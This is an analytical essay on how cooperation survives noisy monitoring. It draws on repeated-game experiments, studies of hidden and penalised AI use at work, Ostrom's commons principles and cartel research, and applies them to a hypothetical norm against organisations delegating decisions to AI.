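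Subjects seem to understand this without calculating it. In the Harvard versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated 63–77% of the time right after a partner's first breach, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Many told Fudenberg and colleagues that they had attributed the first breach to chance. Subjects were also somewhat more forgiving after cooperation had broken down, returning to it in 18–33% of rounds, compared with 6–28% without errors. A separate test of generosity suggested that they acted for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness.

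Aoyagi and colleagues estimated which strategies best fitted their subjects' choices. About a third of the subjects with exact information used lenient strategies, and about half of those with noisy signals did. The strategies used with noisy signals also required subjects to keep track of more. With private signals, a fifth of subjects seemed to keep a running score that rose with each good signal and fell with each bad one, and they cooperated unless it was negative. Kayaba and colleagues dispute these findings and estimate that about 70% of their own subjects used generous tit-for-tat, which looks only at the latest signal and responds to it partly at random. Either kind of leniency would keep a pair cooperating through isolated false alarms.

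### What leniency costs

The last column of the table shows the drawback of leniency. Someone who waits for two bad signals in a row will punish a single breach only 17% of the time. A partner who breaches every second round can expect to get away with it for about 20 rounds, which is longer than most of these games last. Some Harvard subjects tried to exploit this by breaching first and then cooperating, or by cooperating once and then breaching repeatedly in the hope that their partner would blame errors. On the whole, cooperative strategies still earned more in the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, so leniency did not leave players badly off.

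Leniency can go too far when the evidence is very weak. In the Tokyo experiment, a player gained 10 points from a breach and lost 55 if the partner responded by breaching in the next round. With 90% accuracy, a breach raised the chance of a bad signal from 10% to 90%. To cancel the gain, the partner had to be about 24 percentage points less likely to cooperate after a bad signal than after a good one. With 60% accuracy, a breach raised the chance of a bad signal only from 40% to 60%, and the gap had to be 94 percentage points.

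Kayaba and colleagues found gaps of 51 and 17 points. Subjects punished more than they needed to when the signals were good and far too little when the signals were poor. At 60% accuracy, a breach gained 10 points and lost less than 2 to expected retaliation, so a self-interested subject should have breached every time. Hesitating to punish someone on such evidence is decent, but it also removes the deterrent.

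Stronger evidence can make people harsher, so it does not always raise cooperation. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested this on 136 students in Konstanz, using public signals that were wrong 20% of the time. In one version, the errors were independent. In the other, two subjects who had made the same choice always received matching signals, so a cooperating subject who saw a mismatch could be certain that the partner had breached. When only one subject breached, the signals differed 68% of the time.

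Theory predicts more cooperation when such proof is possible, but subjects cooperated 78% of the time with it and 79% without it. Without proof, about three quarters kept cooperating whatever the signals. With it, about 40% used a strategy that ends cooperation for good at the first mismatch. Among experienced subjects, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds with proof and by 9 without. The test was narrow, since cooperation without proof theoretically required an 81% chance of another round and the actual chance was 80%. Still, an auditor who replaced suspicion with certainty might end some restraint that would have lasted under doubt.

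### Talking before every round

Every pair in that experiment had two minutes to chat before a game, which probably helps explain why cooperation started so high. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, measured the effect of talk directly. They combined exact, public and private monitoring with no chat, one chat at the start of a game, or a chat before every round. The noisy signals were wrong 10% of the time, and 458 people took part.

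Between 28% and 43% of experienced subjects cooperated in the first round without chat, compared with more than 90% with chat. When pairs talked only at the start, cooperation fell over 11 rounds by 31 percentage points with public signals and by 35 with private ones. When they talked before every round, it fell by 8 points with public signals and by less than 1 with private ones. When subjects had exact information about each other's actions, one conversation at the start was nearly enough to sustain cooperation, which fell by 10 points.

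Dvorak and Fehrler concluded in 2018 that cooperation with noisy signals is stable only when people can talk before every round, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. In the last three games of each session, cooperation fell by 36 points when people could chat once and by 12 or 13 points when they could chat repeatedly, but the difference in the rate of decline was no longer statistically clear. In the 2024 journal version, they more cautiously describe repeated communication as important for maintaining cooperation.

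Conversation helped partly because it let subjects with private signals share information, and many truthfully told their partners what signals they had received. They also became more lenient. Subjects who had cooperated and then received a private bad signal cooperated again 43% of the time without chat, 59% after one opening chat and 73% with a chat before every round. After a round in which both seemed to have breached, they returned to cooperation 37% of the time if they could talk before the next round, but 7% if they had talked only at the start. Dvorak and Fehrler cite a similar use of conversation in a history of an American sugar cartel, whose members met weekly, partly to work out whether anyone had cheated.

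### What carries over to organisations

The experiments give some reason to doubt that a norm against AI delegation would collapse at the first false alarm. People are more lenient than the grim trigger strategy prescribes, and organisations might be too. But leniency works in the laboratory under conditions that an organisation would rarely have.

Subjects know the error rate because the experimenter tells them. Nobody knows how often an office that leaves its decisions to caseworkers appears to delegate them to AI, so nobody can say how many suspicious signs to wait for. Errors in the laboratory are also independent, so two bad signals in a row rarely happen by accident. But an honest office whose letter template reads like a chatbot's work will look guilty every month, and more letters won't clear it.

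A larger difference is that subjects nearly always get a signal every round, whereas an office's delegation may give none for years. The closest laboratory case is Aoyagi and Fréchette's version with no signal, in which subjects cooperated least. When signals are rare, leniency would let an office delegate for much longer before others reacted. If others reacted to the first exposure, an office with the previous section's 19% yearly chance of exposure could expect to delegate for about five years before the reaction. If they waited for exposures in two consecutive years, it could expect to delegate for about 33 years.

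Most of these results also come from fixed pairs. Aoyagi and colleagues note that when subjects belonged to a group and changed partners every round, earlier experiments found cooperation fragile and possible only in very small groups. The payments were small too, typically 20 to 35 dollars for a session of an hour or two, and it is hard to know how larger stakes would change behavior. People may give the benefit of the doubt more freely when a mistake costs them pennies, but a manager with a large budget at stake may think harder before ending an arrangement that works. Choices labelled A and B also carry none of the stigma or sympathy that people may attach to using AI.

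Regular talk is probably the easiest remedy for organisations to copy, at least in the public sector. Benefits offices could hold a monthly call to compare odd letters and sudden changes in speed. Competing insurers that did the same might face questions from a competition authority. But an office that has begun to delegate to AI would also be on the call, and could use it to explain away the evidence.

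## Do people hide their use of AI, and do others punish it when they see it?

Researchers have also run games in which players choose whether to make a decision themselves or let an AI system make it. These experiments can show whether people delegate more when nobody sees it, and whether others react when they do see it.

### Letting ChatGPT decide

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied 3,552 people online. Of these, 2,905 played five two-player games. In each game, ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, could decide for one of the players, who still received the winnings. The other 647 people tried to spot which decisions came from ChatGPT.

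In one version, ChatGPT took over at random half the time. In another, the player chose whether to delegate, and the partner could respond differently depending on whether a human or ChatGPT had decided. In the last version, the player again chose whether to delegate, but the partner had to act without knowing who had decided.

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In another, the stag hunt, a player does best to cooperate if the partner cooperates and to breach if the partner breaches. In the trust game, one player can send money, which triples on the way, and the other decides how much to return. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 points and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they name the same planet.

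| What the partner did | Knowing a human had decided | Knowing ChatGPT had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returned money in the trust game (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Offered a share in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Demanded a minimum share in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |
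| Named the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

People were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT had decided for the other player. When they were unsure whether it had, they behaved much as they did towards a human, even though they expected others to delegate often. Players who delegated in secret therefore avoided this reaction.

Players delegated 38% of their decisions when their partner could see it and 41% when their partner could not. (A 2024 preprint of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, gave the second figure as 42%.) The difference is statistically clear but small. Each player had seven decisions, so secrecy led to about one extra delegated decision for every five players. Most of the delegation did not depend on secrecy, perhaps partly because players who delegated could skip writing a short justification.

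The difference may be small partly because players lost little when their partner could see that they used ChatGPT. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Dvorak and colleagues used, a player represented by ChatGPT could expect 3.24 points if the partner responded as if to a human, and 2.96 if the partner knew ChatGPT was playing. Players also met each partner only once, so nobody could retaliate later. An office that saves hundreds of hours a week with AI and fears a scandal has more reason to care about secrecy, so visibility might affect its behaviour more.

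The partners probably weren't punishing anyone, either. They were about as generous and cooperative when the player had chosen to delegate as when ChatGPT had taken over by chance, which suggests that they distrusted ChatGPT rather than resented the choice to use it. On a scale from 0 to 4, players rated the appropriateness of open delegation at 2.5 and secret delegation at 2.6. The participants did not seem to have a norm against delegation.

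Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, looked directly for a norm against AI delegation. They paid 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to guess how most others would rate various ways of dividing money, which comes close to measuring Bicchieri's normative expectations. People considered an offer somewhat less appropriate if a language model made it on someone's behalf, and rejecting such an offer more appropriate. But they did not mind a language model rejecting offers for someone. People may therefore support a norm against AI delegation more for some kinds of decision than for others.

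The 647 raters in Dvorak and colleagues' study had trouble recognising delegation. They saw pairs of decisions, one made by a human and one by ChatGPT, and did better than chance in only one of five games, the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. When they also saw written reasons for the decisions, they did better than chance in four of the five games, partly because ChatGPT's reasons were more technical. But that version of ChatGPT dates from January 2023, and newer models can imitate a human explanation far better.

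### Paying to punish AI users

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up their own money to punish someone for using AI. They first had 143 workers count emojis in five pictures, for a bonus of 20 pence per correct answer. Most could press a button to see an answer from Google's Gemini that the researchers had already checked. Some of these workers knew that other people would see how often they pressed it, and some had to report their own use.

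A representative sample of 491 British adults then acted as judges. Each received 40 pence and could spend it to destroy the bonuses of workers who had answered every question correctly. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of bonus, so 20 pence could eliminate a worker's whole £1 bonus. The judges gained nothing from this. The table shows the average share of the bonus they destroyed.

| Pictures for which the worker used AI | Judges saw actual use | Judges saw only the worker's report |
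|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Punishment rose steadily with use. Judges destroyed an average of 36% of the bonus for full use, but the median judge destroyed 20%, so the average is partly due to a minority of harsh judges. Judges also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to AI, so some of the punishment was spite. Still, many people paid to punish workers for pressing a button that the experimenters had given them. They might punish more if the workers had promised not to press it, but the experiment did not test this.

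In the first row, workers who said they had used no AI lost more than workers who the judges knew had used none. The difference, which Niszczota and Grützner call a credibility gap, is less than 2 percentage points. It is clear in a statistical model that fits a trend across all levels of AI use, but neither group lost clearly more than workers without access to AI.

Even a small gap is a problem for a norm that relies on organisations to declare their own compliance. In this experiment, a worker who used AI for everything lost about 32 pence by admitting it and 11.5 pence by denying it. Lying therefore saved about 21 pence, and the judges' suspicion reduced that saving by less than 2 pence. Honest workers who had used no AI lost the same amount to suspicion, because the judges could not tell them from liars.

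The problem would grow if lying became common. The judges acted roughly as if one denial in fourteen came from a worker who had used AI for every picture. If they had suspected half of all denials, and punished in proportion, an honest non-user would have lost about 23 pence. That worker would then have been only about 10 pence better off than someone who admitted full use. As more people lie, honest non-users earn less and have more reason to start using AI. Some people tell the truth even when nobody can check, which would slow this decline.

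The experiment may overstate or understate these effects. The stakes were pennies, and the task was counting emojis, which is very different from deciding a disability claim. Workers had to report a number, whereas most people who hide their AI use just don't mention it. Judges also saw claims of no use alongside admissions of heavy use, which may have made them more suspicious.

### The price of admitting it

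In ordinary work, the usual penalty is a worse reputation. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 people and found that those who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do. Their 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, describes a hiring task with real incentives in which people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that colleagues may also become less helpful.

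Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclose their AI use lose others' trust, whether the disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. The loss appeared in all 13 of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. It was smaller but still present among people who liked technology.

Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. For someone who cares only about keeping trust, disclosure is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is greater than the loss of trust from disclosure divided by the loss from exposure. The benefits office has a 19% chance of exposure in a year, so over that year it would do better to disclose only if exposure reduced trust by more than five times as much as disclosure.

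Observers may also penalise people who keep the norm and use AI only for advice or drafting. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust even when the AI had only proofread the work. If observers disapprove of every use of AI, a caseworker who uses it only to summarise files has a reason to hide that too, so concealment is weak evidence that AI is making the decisions.

Disapproval seems to depend on how common AI use is among the observers. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which engineers reviewed identical code. They rated its author as 9% less competent if they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that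 this penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

Butler and colleagues ran a similar test on 447 engineers at Microsoft, 98% of whom used AI to write code. Each reviewed four pieces of code labeled with the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings, and the results ruled out a penalty as large as the earlier one, but a junior rank lowered ratings of both the code and its author. The researchers did not check how many reviewers had noticed the AI label, and the study covers only one company. If the pattern holds elsewhere, peers will punish AI use only while many of them still abstain. For example, if all insurers let software decide claims, they would have little reason to look down on one another for it, although their customers might still object.

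### How many people keep quiet?

*Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an early study of concealment, surveyed 180 people who used language models and found that 62% said they had hidden their use at some point. Many of their examples involved health, sex or other private matters, where they wanted to hide the topic more than the AI. In the 77 cases where the AI itself was the secret, the most common reason was the person's own moral doubt, such as a feeling of cheating. Others feared that people would think them incapable or insincere.

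Zhang and colleagues then asked 300 users what they would do in an imaginary situation. The table compares searching for information with five other tasks, including schoolwork, professional work and personal messages.

| Intention | Searching for information | The other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Would not mention the AI unasked | 40% | 72% |
| Would hide it even if asked | 16% | 54% |

If the people who would hide their AI use when asked are among those who would not mention it, only about a quarter of those who would not mention it would answer a direct question honestly. These are stated intentions from the winter of 2023–24, when chatbots were newer, and people may act differently when they could lose a job for lying. A formal pledge might also make them more honest, though some academic reviewers have used AI after agreeing not to.

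Larger and more recent figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who use AI at work, 57% said they had avoided revealing it or had presented AI-generated content as their own. This figure includes people who did so only rarely, so it does not show that most of them routinely hide their use. But some people may not admit to hiding it even in an anonymous survey.

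Many employees say they have used AI against company rules, for example by uploading company information to a public tool. Such reports were most common among employees who said their employer had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% under a policy that guided AI use and 33% where there was no policy. This does not necessarily mean that bans encourage misuse, since a ban turns more behaviour into a violation and some employers may have introduced one because staff were already misusing AI.

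Colleagues often notice AI use. In the same survey, 63% had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately at work. A marketing manager interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) could tell when colleagues had used AI because he knew what they could do without it. Freelancers' clients usually lack that familiarity. According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers also have a strong motive to hide their use of AI because they depend on public reviews.

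### When an organisation does the hiding

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals, such as an employee who hides chatbot use from a manager. An insurer that hides its claims software from customers is a different case, and a norm against AI delegation has to cover both.

An employee who hides their use of AI can put their organisation in breach without its knowledge. Suppose a caseworker pastes benefit claims into a chatbot and copies out the answers. The office may sincerely say that humans decide every case, and its list of approved software will support that statement. An auditor who checked only the office's own systems would miss the breach. This could easily happen, since 70% of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey who use AI at work use free public tools, compared with 42% who use tools from their employer.

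Managers who delegate to AI have different motives from an embarrassed employee. People are unlikely to call an insurer lazy for automating its claims, and investors may approve, but the insurer still has some reason to hide what it does. Only 12% of employees in the survey wanted AI to have more say than humans in management decisions such as hiring and pay. *AI disclosure dilemma*, from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, reports a 2022 finding that news organisations also lose trust when they disclose that AI wrote a story.

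An organisation may find a secret harder to keep than an individual would, because more people know it. Any of the staff who approve drafts in 20 seconds could talk, but they may stay quiet because they need the job or feel implicated. Outsiders who learn the truth may have no way to punish the organisation. A player in Dvorak and colleagues' games could stop cooperating, but someone who needs a disability benefit can't take the claim to another office.

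The survey gives an indirect clue about how open organisations are about their use of AI. Among employees at organisations that use AI, only half in advanced economies and two thirds in emerging economies agreed that people there are told when AI makes or informs decisions about them. Many of these employees may not know what their employer tells people, and an organisation may fail to mention AI without intending to conceal it.

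The experiments don't show how much more an organisation would delegate to AI if nobody could see it doing so. The 3-point difference among players who met once for small sums is a poor guide to how an insurer with thousands of claims would behave. To find out, researchers would have to vary what outsiders can see of real organisations and then measure who makes the decisions. An organisation with something to hide would probably refuse them the access they need.

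## What do shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems show about monitoring and penalties?

Researchers have varied monitoring in villages that share a forest or a water supply. Economists call a resource like this a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people from using it and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. Each user gains by taking a little more, but if everyone does so, the resource runs out. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin called this "the tragedy of the commons", and many scholars thought only governments or private owners could prevent it.

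The political scientist Elinor Ostrom knew of communities that had managed without either, some of them for centuries. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, asked why they had succeeded where others failed. According to Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas (2009), in *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, she first looked for particular rules that worked consistently, and found none. She then proposed eight broader principles, which she still considered speculative:

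1. **Boundaries:** it is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. **Fit:** the rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in line with what they contribute.
3. **Participation:** most users can help to change the rules.
4. **Monitoring:** the people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. **Graduated sanctions:** penalties depend on how serious an offence is and rise if it continues.
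6. **Dispute resolution:** users can settle conflicts quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. **Right to organise:** the government does not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nesting:** in large systems, small groups work within bigger ones.

Ostrom saw monitoring and sanctions as the central issue. The users in her cases monitored and punished one another, although theorists had expected them to leave both tasks to others, as the players in Axelrod's norms game were tempted to do.

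### How taking turns exposes a thief

Farmers near Valencia in Spain have shared the water of the River Turia for at least 550 years. Most of their farms are smaller than a hectare, and rain is scarce, so a farmer is often tempted to steal water. When the river is low, as it usually is, they take turns:

1. Water reaches the farms in a fixed order, generally from the head of a channel to its tail.
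2. When it arrives, a farmer opens a gate and takes as much as the crops need. There is no time limit, but wasting water is against the rules.
3. The next farmer can't predict exactly when this will end. Anyone whose gate is still shut when the water comes has to wait for the next round.
4. The next farmer therefore works close to the canal, and can easily see what the farmer ahead is doing.

When farmers take turns irrigating, the farmer waiting for water can see whether the one using it wastes any, and the farmer using it can see whether the next one opens a gate too early. Neither has to set aside time for monitoring, which Ostrom describes as a by-product of wanting to use one's own turn fully.

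The farmers also pay guards to patrol the canals. An elected official, who must farm land on the same canal, supervises the guards and can lose the job if the water is shared unfairly. Anyone can bring a complaint to a court that meets on Thursdays outside Valencia's cathedral. Many farmers usually look on, so they learn what one person saw.

Two surviving books of fines from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system, give some idea of how well this worked. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards initiated about two thirds of them and farmers the rest. Roughly 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that 1,000 irrigators had about 25 chances each to steal in a year, so the recorded rate of theft was 0.8%. She points out that even four times that rate would be remarkably low. But the books don't include thefts that went unnoticed. If guards and neighbours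 noticed only one theft in twenty, the real rate was 16%.

### Why the first fine can be small

Castellón's rules allowed heavy fines, but the fines actually charged were "a few pennies at the most". The official in charge kept two thirds of each fine and the accuser received the rest, so people gained a little by reporting a thief, whereas punishing someone in Axelrod's game lowers the punisher's own score.

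Ostrom explains how such a small fine could be enough. A farmer who is caught stealing has to stop, and learns that others who steal will probably be caught too. This is partly reassuring, because most people will keep a rule if they believe that others are keeping it and not taking advantage of them. Ostrom calls this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term from the political scientist Margaret Levi. The fine is also a warning, since the neighbours will hear about it and a repeat offender can expect a heavier penalty, in some communities even banishment. A heavy fine might only cause resentment in a farmer who usually behaves well but is desperate to save a crop.

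In Castellón, two thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again. That fits Ostrom's explanation, although some of them may have become better at hiding their breaches.

A calculation with the invented benefits offices shows what escalating penalties add. Suppose that others flag an innocent office in 5% of months and a breaching office in 50%. The penalty is 1 point for an office's first flag in a year and doubles with each further flag, and the count restarts each January.

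| Months in which the office breaches | Gain from breaching, at 3 points a month | Average fines with doubling | Average fines at a flat 1 point per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 36 | 129 | 6 |

Doubling hardly affects innocent offices but makes constant delegation very expensive. It doesn't deter a single breach, though, and an office that planned its year in advance would do best to breach in four months of the year. Small fines therefore have to be combined with another deterrent, such as the humiliation a Castellón farmer felt when caught.

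Communities sometimes leave breaches unpunished. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the common forest. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathized and expected the hardship to end, and the forest survived. A benefits office with a backlog could ask for the same tolerance, but the backlog might be permanent.

### Do the principles hold elsewhere?

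Ostrom chose these commons because they had lasted while others had failed. They show how successful systems work, but failed systems may also have had guards and small fines, so a test must include failures. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) reviewed 91 studies and coded 77 cases as successes or failures where the evidence was clear enough. A case supports a principle if the principle was present and the system succeeded, or if it was absent and the system failed.

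| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Supporting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) | 50 of 63 (79%) |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 35 of 38 (92%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 25 of 36 (69%) |

Who the monitors answer to seems to matter even more than whether there are any. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that both had paid guards. In one, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid them, users did not supervise them, and people had begun to take too much timber by the end of the study. Penalties also have to be enforced. Three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

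I would not read the percentages as the effect of adding a monitor.

Only 38 of the 77 cases had usable information about accountability, and writers may be more likely to mention it when it helps explain the outcome. The condition of a resource can also affect whether people monitor it. A statistical study of 95 Indian forests, which Cox and colleagues cite, found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is already doing badly.

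Araral criticized the review in *Ostrom, Hardin and the commons*. Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold (2016) replied in *Design principles in commons science*, correcting what they saw as factual errors but accepting two important points. First, the variables are hard to separate. A village that supervises its guards probably also writes its own rules and settles its own disputes, so counting one principle at a time partly measures the others. Second, studies of the commons lump different outcomes together. A healthy forest and a long-lived village committee can both count as success, though a committee may survive while its forest shrinks.

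In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. They used an experimental game to identify members who cooperate if others do. Groups with more of these members had better forest outcomes, and monitoring was one of the main ways these members enforced cooperation. This suggests that monitoring depends on people who care enough to do it, but the study did not assign monitoring at random.

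### What happens when outsiders introduce monitoring

Comparing villages with and without guards can mislead, because some villages hire guards when their forests are failing. Random assignment avoids this problem. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The researchers introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. According to Purohit's brief on the trials, organisers trained and paid local monitors, who reported on water or forests for at least a year. Residents then received the findings through leaflets or meetings.

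In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter. Uptake was much lower in Brazil, where the partner organisations were less present and some equipment was unusable. Across the trials, monitoring reduced use of the resource and raised residents' knowledge and satisfaction, all by what Slough and colleagues call "modest amounts". Monitoring reduced use most where overuse was worst.

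The organisers of the Peruvian trial sent satellite alerts about deforestation to 39 of 76 indigenous communities and paid members to patrol. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Peru* reports an estimated reduction in tree cover loss of 8.4 hectares per community in the first year, but describes the estimate as imprecise. In Costa Rica, villages with monitoring pumped modestly less groundwater after a year, according to the Dutch university WUR.

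Monitoring did not consistently change stewardship, which includes people's own norms against damaging the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. So people may take less because others are watching, without believing more strongly that they should. They may also take the resource from somewhere else. In the Ugandan trial, monitoring had no effect on the main index of forest use, and more forest was lost outside the monitored areas than in comparison villages. The researchers tentatively concluded that villagers had moved some of their cutting to avoid sanctions. An insurer might likewise go back to having people decide the claims that auditors sample and let software decide the rest.

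These trials are the best evidence that monitoring itself has an effect, but they did not isolate that effect. Communities received workshops, training, pay and information together, and any of these might have helped. The trials also lasted only about a year, compared with centuries in Valencia.

### When the commons is an ocean or a river basin

A norm against AI delegation would apply to far more people than an irrigation canal serves. Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014), in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, compared five large systems: Indonesia's forests, Atlantic bluefin tuna, the Great Barrier Reef, the River Rhine and the ozone layer. The reef, the Rhine and the ozone layer had strong monitoring of the resource and did best. Monitoring of users was less strongly associated with results.

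Fleischman and colleagues list sanctions among the principles their cases support, but their detailed findings are mixed. Weak sanctions accompanied poor results for tuna and Indonesian forests, while countries complied with the ozone treaty although nobody had ever used its trade sanctions. No case clearly showed that graduated sanctions made a difference. The cases also did not support the idea that monitors must answer to the users, since government agencies did most of the monitoring and sometimes did it well. Nor did they support the principle that users need the right to organise. Five cases chosen partly for convenience can only suggest hypotheses, but they give some hope that a regulator could do the monitoring that neighbours do in a village.

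Large firms along the Rhine reported their own discharges and faced sanctions, and pollution from their pipes fell. Nobody monitored the farmers, whose pollution washes off thousands of fields, and it proved much harder to reduce. Similarly, an insurer that runs all its claims through one AI system should be easier to monitor than employees who each paste a few cases into a chatbot.

### Ostrom's principles applied to AI delegation

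Each principle has a counterpart for organisations that promise to keep decisions in human hands, but some fit badly.

| Principle | What it might mean for AI delegation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | A list of members and of the decisions that need a human | People disagree about defaults that staff usually accept |
| Fit | Stricter rules for disability claims than for parking permits, and money for the extra staff | The office pays for restraint, while much of the benefit goes to others |
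| Participation | Caseworkers and claimants help to write the rules | Managers and ministries usually choose the software |
| Monitoring | People who lose from delegation notice it during their ordinary work | Outsiders see only a letter |
| Graduated sanctions | A correction after the first breach, then fines or closer inspection | Someone has to prove each breach before counting it |
| Dispute resolution | A quick, cheap hearing for an accused office | The dispute may turn on what a caseworker was thinking |
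| Right to organise | Regulators let a profession or industry police its own rule | Competition law may limit agreements between firms |
| Nesting | Offices, regions and a national body each check the level below | The national body may have set the targets that caused the breach |

Graduated sanctions are probably the easiest part to apply to a norm against AI delegation. A mild first penalty could alert an office that had drifted into rubber-stamping an AI's decisions while it still had caseworkers who could make them. Monitoring is harder to copy, because a farmer waiting at the canal is there when someone steals water, recognises the theft at once and loses water because of it.

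### Who could be the next irrigator?

Colleagues are the closest equivalent to the people who monitor shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. A caseworker can see someone at the next desk approving claims in 20 seconds, and has a reason to mind, because anyone who spends 45 minutes on a file will look slow. But the easiest way to catch up is to do the same. Unlike Valencia's guards, who answer to the farmers, caseworkers answer to the manager who set the targets, and may risk their jobs by complaining.

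Claimants lose most from a careless refusal, but they do not see the decision being made. *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* describes the usual hope for monitoring by people who use public services, which is that information leads citizens to put pressure on providers, who then behave better. Claimants lack that information from the start. A farmer in Castellón also had about 25 turns a year to learn what normal behaviour looked like, while someone may claim a disability benefit once in a lifetime. Claimants whose applications succeed have little reason to ask who decided.

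The company that supplies the software may be best able to detect breaches. It could use its logs to see how long each draft stayed open and how often anyone changed it. However, a supplier that reported its customers would soon lose some of them, and it may earn more when they rely on its product more heavily.

Rival insurers have a stronger motive, since a competitor that saves on staff can undercut them. They can see its prices and job advertisements, and they sometimes hire its former employees, but none of this proves whether people decide its claims. A suspicious rival may also find it more profitable to copy the competitor than to expose it. Benefits offices don't compete for claimants, so they lack this motive.

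An office could try to change how files move so that one caseworker relies on another's work, much as an irrigator relies on the previous one to leave enough water. For example, one caseworker could decide a claim and another could explain the decision to the claimant, using the first one's notes and asking about anything unclear. The second caseworker would then need the first to have understood the file, and would have an awkward conversation if they had not. This takes staff time, and it works only if the second caseworker doesn't turn to the software for an explanation. Unlike a farmer, who can't make more water, a caseworker who lacks a colleague's reasons can generate plausible ones in seconds.

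## Does it matter how many actors there are and how much a breach gains?

Price-fixing cartels offer a test of whether numbers matter, since they vary in size from two firms to several hundred.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of the research, includes a simple reason economists expect large cartels to fail. If n identical firms share a monopoly profit of 1 per period, each receives 1/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others can take the whole profit once, after which competition eliminates everyone's profit. If d is again the weight of the next period, staying loyal is worth 1/(n(1 − d)) in total, which is at least as much as the gain from cheating only if n is at most 1/(1 − d). With d at 0.9, the largest stable cartel has ten members.

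### Large cartels can last

Real cartels often exceed this limit. In the samples that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, but some lasted decades. Cartels are not especially fragile by business standards, since 61.5% of the firms that entered American industries in one study had left within five years.

The number of members in a cartel was a poor guide to how long it lasted. Richard Posner's 1970 study of American prosecutions found that 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. There were only 28 larger cartels, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that larger cartels ended sooner. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since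 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, and the number of members had no detectable effect on the risk of collapse. However, they had only 7.4 members on average and never more than 35, so they are weak evidence about a norm that thousands of organisations would have to keep.

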